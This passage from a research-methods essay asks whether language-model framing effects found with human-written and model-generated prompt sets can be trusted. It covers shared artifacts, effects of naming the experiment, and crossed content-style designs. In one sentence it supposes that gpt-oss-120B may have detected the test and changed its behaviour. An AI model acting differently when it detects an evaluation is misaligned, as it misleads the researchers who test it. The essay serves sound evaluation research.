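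Schupbach also shows that, if the explanations exclude one another, the new result adds more support when the eliminated rival was more plausible and fitted the earlier evidence better. For example, a researcher who has seen the human-written results might assign a probability of 50% to the manipulation, 30% to the bookkeepers' phrasing and 20% to something in the brief. If the generated set rules out the phrasing and fits the other two equally well, the probability of the manipulation rises to 0.50 / 0.70 ≈ 71%. If the phrasing had started at 2% and the brief at 48%, the probability of the manipulation would rise only to 0.50 / 0.98 ≈ 51%.

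Schupbach intends his account to cover theoretical models as well as experiments. *Robustness Reexamined* (Harris, 2025) examines the account's limits for theoretical models. Variant pairs are closer to Brown's samples than to theoretical models, because researchers run them and observe the results.

### How much agreement is worth

A simpler calculation has only two explanations. Either the effect is real, meaning that the manipulation causes it, or it is an artifact, meaning that some accidental feature of the prompts or the procedure causes it. The researcher starts with even odds. If the effect is real, the two sets will agree with a probability of 0.9 (not 1, because chance or a few bad pairs can spoil the match). If an artifact would produce agreement with a probability of *a*, then

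P(real | agreement) = (0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × *a*).

| Probability *a* that an artifact produces agreement | Belief that the effect is real after agreement | Belief after disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.82 | 0.11 |
| 0.8 | 0.53 | 0.33 |

The value of 0.2 fits two sets that have little in common, because an artifact in one would seldom appear in the other. Agreement then raises the belief that an effect is real from 0.50 to 0.82. If the sets share the artifact, the value of 0.8 fits, and agreement hardly changes that belief. If an artifact were certain to produce agreement, agreement would lower the belief slightly, to 0.47, because a real effect does not always appear in both sets.

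The researcher can't calculate *a* from the data and has to estimate it from how the sets were made, where it is easy to be too optimistic. More sets help only if they could expose the artifact. With *a* at 0.2, a third set that agreed would raise belief from 0.82 to 0.95 if it was equally able to expose the artifact, but five more generators working from the same faulty brief would mostly reproduce the fault.

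### What both sets can share

Wimsatt calls agreement between methods that only seem independent "illusory robustness". His example is research on group selection, the idea that evolution can favour traits because they help whole groups. Nearly all of the twelve mathematical models he discusses, which were built by various biologists, predicted that group selection would rarely matter. Then the biologist Michael Wade bred flour beetles in the laboratory and found that group selection could overpower selection between individuals. He also found five unrealistic assumptions that were widespread in the models, each of which worked against group selection. Every model made at least three of them, and five models made all five. Differences of opinion among the biologists had not prevented the error, since some of them were sympathetic to group selection.

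A human-written and a model-generated set can share an artifact in at least five places:

- The brief may supply the decisive words. If it speaks of money the bakery could "lose" or "keep", both kinds of writer may copy those verbs, and the target may be reacting to them more than to the idea of a loss.
- The scenario may produce an effect that doesn't occur elsewhere. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* includes a test of anchoring, the tendency of an estimate to drift towards a number mentioned beforehand. The number had no effect on gpt-oss-120B's typical answers about general knowledge, but for invented quantities the model more or less repeated it. Two sets that both used invented quantities would agree on an enormous effect.
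- The answer format may force a choice. An assistant that has to answer "correct" or "leave" cannot ask the owner a question, which might have been its usual response to both versions.
- The scorer may misread the same replies in both sets. In the same study, the program at first counted refusals as unreadable answers, because the model typed curly apostrophes and the program searched for straight ones. In one test of how the model divides points between groups, this hid refusal rates of up to 24%.
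- The target may recognise a famous experiment and give the answer it associates with it.

Some of these are easy to check. A colleague can write a second brief without seeing the first, and a different program or person can rescore the existing responses.

### When the model knows the experiment

The framing test in Joy Bose's *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* shows how large the last problem can be. The test separately varied whether the prompt named the experiment or presented the choice as a routine task, and whether the scenario was the textbook disease outbreak or an invented logistics failure. The table gives the framing effect for gpt-oss-120B, measured as the percentage-point drop in choices of the sure option when the outcomes are framed as losses. For people, the drop is about 50 points.

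| Scenario | Experiment not named | Experiment named |
|---|---|---|
| Disease outbreak | 2.0 | 61.9 |
| Invented failure in logistics | 1.9 | 78.7 |

A human-written set and a generated set would probably both show a large effect if the system prompt included a sentence stating that this model was taking part in a framing study, and almost no effect without it. Because the sets would agree in both cases, researchers could not tell from the agreement that this one sentence determined the result.

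Another shared sentence reversed the effect. When the system prompt named the experiment and also described the model as skeptical, independent-minded and comfortable disagreeing with others, the effect fell from 62 to −32 points in the outbreak scenario and from 79 to −46 in the invented one, meaning that the model now preferred the gamble when the outcomes were gains.

The framing test covered only gpt-oss-120B, with one scenario of each kind. The textbook scenario without the name produced almost no framing effect, which suggests that resembling the famous experiment was not enough to produce one in this model. Other models may differ, since the six in Chandramouli and Gernand's experiment reacted strongly to framing in scenarios modelled on the outbreak problem, and recognition of the problem could be part of the reason.

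Bose proposes giving the experiment a wrong name, a further test that the study did not run. For example, a model could be told that it is in an anchoring study. If it no longer shows the framing effect, it was probably following the label. If it still shows the effect, it may have identified the experiment from the task itself.

### What agreement leaves open

Several mechanisms could explain even a well-supported effect. When the prompt named the experiment, gpt-oss-120B may have followed a learned pattern for framing experiments, or it may have detected the test and changed its behaviour. Both explanations predict the same figures, so reproducing those figures with a second set of prompts would not help to choose between the explanations.

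Agreement between the sets is also evidence only about the model tested. Bose adapted a classic conformity experiment, in which several scripted participants give the same wrong answer about the length of a line. Naming the experiment raised the share of runs in which gpt-oss-120B conformed from 0% to 83%. Two Llama models stayed below 1% whether or not the experiment was named.

Agreement between the sets also does not show what happens in real use, where the framed sentence may appear in a long conversation about other things, because the writers of both sets were following instructions. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera (2026), in *Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research*, make the related point that a perfectly stable measurement can still be biased in the same way every time.

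### Five possible outcomes

The comparison can come out in five main ways, and each calls for a different next step.

| Outcome | Likely explanations | Next test |
|---|---|---|
| Same direction and size (the difference lies within the equivalence margin) | The manipulation causes the effect, or both sets share an artifact | Change something that both sets share, such as the brief, scenario, answer format or scorer |
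| Same direction, different size | One source states the contrast more strongly, names an action more often or covers other topics | Compare pairs with similar strength ratings, then cross content and style |
| Effect in one set only | One source has a habit that creates or hides the effect, some prompts failed, or there are too few pairs | Estimate the source interaction, count unreadable answers and recruit new writers |
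| Opposite directions | The sources understood the brief differently, one set contains hints, or the scoring is reversed for one set | Have readers who don't know the source state what each version implies, and check the scoring by hand |
| Equal means but unequal spread | One set repeats a few wordings, or has fewer writers | Remove near-duplicates, match the number of writers and look at each pair's effect |

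An effect can be statistically significant in only one set even when there is no good evidence that the sets differ. Suppose the effect is 12 points with the human-written prompts (95% interval 4 to 20) and 8 points with the generated prompts (−1 to 17). Only the first effect is significant, but the difference between the two is 4 points, with an interval of about −8 to 16, which includes zero.

Materials written by two groups of people can produce effects in opposite directions, just as human-written and model-generated prompts can. In *Crowdsourcing hypothesis tests* (2020), 15 research teams independently designed materials to test the same five hypotheses about topics such as moral judgement and negotiation. More than 15,000 participants were randomly assigned to the different versions. For four of the five hypotheses, materials from different teams gave statistically significant effects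 in opposite directions. A researcher should therefore check how much results vary between writers of the same kind before attributing a disagreement to whether people or models wrote the prompts.

The two sets can show the same average effect even when the effect varies more across prompt pairs in one set than in the other. This difference is easy to overlook because the averages agree, but it affects how often the effect reverses. If the average effect is 10 points and the effects of individual pairs are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 10, about 16% of pairs will show the reverse effect. With a standard deviation of 2, practically none will.

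Repetitive writing would produce a narrow spread in the generated set. When Xu and Malkin compared answers to an open survey question, the average embedding similarity was 0.535 among the model-written answers and 0.347 among the human ones. The model-written answers also mentioned more themes each (a median of four, against one for the human answers), so they can look richer individually and still be more alike as a group.

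The spread may also reflect the number of writers. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera criticise an earlier study for comparing variation across several models with variation within a single pool of human workers. They recommend comparing several models with several groups of people. Comparing eight bookkeepers with one generator would have the same flaw in reverse, so a fair comparison needs several generators too.

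### Separating content from style

If the two sets give different results, the cause may be the prompts' content or their style. Content includes the facts, their order and whether the prompt names an action. Style includes vocabulary, sentence structure and formality. Comparing the original sets can't separate the two effects, because every generated prompt has both a model's content and a model's style.

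This is a general problem in research on the effects of texts. *Causal Inference with Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2024) describes it in terms of confounding features, which influence the outcome, may go along with the feature of interest, and are not directly observed. Feldman, Venugopal and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments*, found that simple estimates which ignore them can be badly biased, and they adjust for this statistically. A researcher who controls the prompts can also break the link by design. People rewrite the model-generated prompts in their own style, and models restyle the human-written ones. Suppose this gives the following framing effects, in invented percentage points:

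| | Human style | Model style |
|---|---|---|
| Human content | 16 | 18 |
| Model content | 21 | 23 |

The original difference between the sets was 23 − 16 = 7 points. Averaged over both styles, the model's content adds [(21 − 16) + (23 − 18)] / 2 = 5 points. Averaged over both kinds of content, the model's style adds [(18 − 16) + (23 − 21)] / 2 = 2 points. So most of the difference comes from what the generated prompts mention.

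The averages can mislead if the effects of content and style depend on each other. If the 18 and the 21 were both 16, the same formulas would give an effect of 3.5 points each for content and style, although neither would have any effect without the other. The researcher should therefore report all four figures.

Rewriting can itself change a prompt, for instance by smoothing out an awkward sentence. To keep this from distorting the comparison, people should also rewrite prompts by other people, and models should rewrite prompts by other models, so that every prompt in the table has been rewritten once.

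A model's style is hard to remove by editing. Baumler, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Can You Make It Sound Like You?*, had 81 participants revise model-written drafts of personal texts such as wedding vows. The revisions moved the drafts towards each participant's own style, as measured with embeddings, but the drafts stayed closer to model-written text than to what the participant wrote unaided. Participants considered their revised drafts just as representative of their style as their own writing, so asking them whether the model's style is gone would not reveal what remains. In the crossed design, leftover model style would make the effect of style look too small. Giving people a list of the facts in each prompt instead of the prompt itself should reduce this problem.

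Restyling by models carries the opposite risk, that it can change the content. Even when Abdulhai and colleagues asked for minimal edits to student essays, the models used 31–56% fewer pronouns and 40–87% more adjectives. A model might turn "you lose $400" into "a significant $400 loss", which is less personal and stronger. The readers who checked the original pairs should check the rewritten ones too.

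With clear instructions, models can imitate human style fairly well. *PersonaFactory* (2026) describes a system that rewrites prompts to match profiles of different users. The system worked best when the profile described how the person writes. In a preliminary study, expert raters took the rewrites for human-written 59% of the time and were only slightly better than chance at telling them from real messages. Rewriting made synthetic prompts more varied but real users' messages somewhat less varied. A restyled human-written set may therefore have a smaller spread than the original for reasons unrelated to framing.

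"Style" still covers several features, and the crossed design can't show which of them matters. *Isolated Causal Effects of Natural Language* (2024) sets a more demanding goal, which is to estimate the effect of one piece of wording averaged over all possible variations of the rest of the text. No experiment can try every variation, but each additional writer brings the estimate a little closer to that average.

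### Should human-written prompts be the standard?

When the two sets disagree, the best argument for trusting the human-written one is that it is more realistic. An assistant that people use should be tested on what people write, and models imitate users poorly. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 451 people with 31 models that played the user in the same customer-service tasks. The simulated users were too cooperative, too uniform in style and rarely frustrated or ambiguous, so the assistants succeeded more often with them than with real people.

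*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) also found a mismatch, though not always in the same direction. Simulated users made assistants look better on moderately difficult tasks and worse on hard ones. Success rates differed by up to 9 percentage points depending on which model played the user, and the simulation was least accurate for speakers of African American English and Indian English. Both studies show that a generated message can't simply replace a user's, but they measured success in whole conversations, so they don't show that framing effects would be distorted too.

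A commissioned human prompt isn't necessarily realistic either. According to *Mind the Gap* (2025), people write less politely to an AI assistant than to another person, with poorer grammar and a smaller vocabulary. A bookkeeper paid to write two tidy sentences for a researcher may not write as they would to an AI assistant at work. Models also write some of the text that assistants read. Abdulhai and colleagues cite an analysis in which 21% of the peer reviews for a large AI conference in 2026 were model-generated. For an assistant that processes such text, generated prompts are part of the real input.

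The argument against using human-written prompts as the standard is that people make mistakes and have habits of their own. In *Crowdsourcing hypothesis tests*, almost none of the variation in results was due to the teams' skill at designing materials, so choosing a better writer would not have removed it. A human standard also carries over the writers' omissions. In the re-analysis of questions about AI risk, matching the generated questions to human-written topics brought the two sets into closer agreement but left out subjects that the researchers wanted to test.

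Which prompts should serve as the standard depends on the claim. For a claim about how an assistant responds to its users, the best reference is a sample of real messages, followed by prompts written by many people from the same group as the users. For a claim that loss wording itself changes the model's behaviour, neither human-written nor model-generated prompts have priority. If the effect appears in one set and clearly not in the other, that counts against the general claim, regardless of which set is more natural.

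### What to disclose

Readers can judge an agreement between the sets only if they know what the sets have in common. Two general guides cover part of this information. *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (2025) requires the exact model version, its configuration and the date of the study. *GUIDE-LLM*, a checklist for the behavioural and social sciences, calls for separate entries if several models serve different purposes. In a framing experiment, these models would be the generators, the target and any model that screens prompts or scores responses.

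Researchers don't usually report every prompt they tried on the way to a result, which, as Timoneda and Vallejo Vera point out, leaves room for both honest error and selective reporting. A comparison of prompt sources should therefore disclose:

- the complete brief, who wrote it, and any differences between the instructions for people and for generators
- the number of human writers, how the researcher recruited them, what they knew about the hypothesis, and how the researcher checked for AI use
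- the settings and full prompt of each generator, the number of candidates it wrote per pair, and any known relation between the generators, the target and the scoring model
- every variant pair with its source, including rejected, repaired and pilot versions and the reasons for rejecting or changing them
- the system prompt, the answer format and the scoring rules, along with the number of refusals and unreadable answers for each source and version
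- the framing effect of each pair, as well as the average and spread for each set
- the source interaction with its interval, the equivalence margin, and the date on which the researcher fixed the margin
- everything the two sets share, and which of these features the researcher changed to see whether the effect would survive
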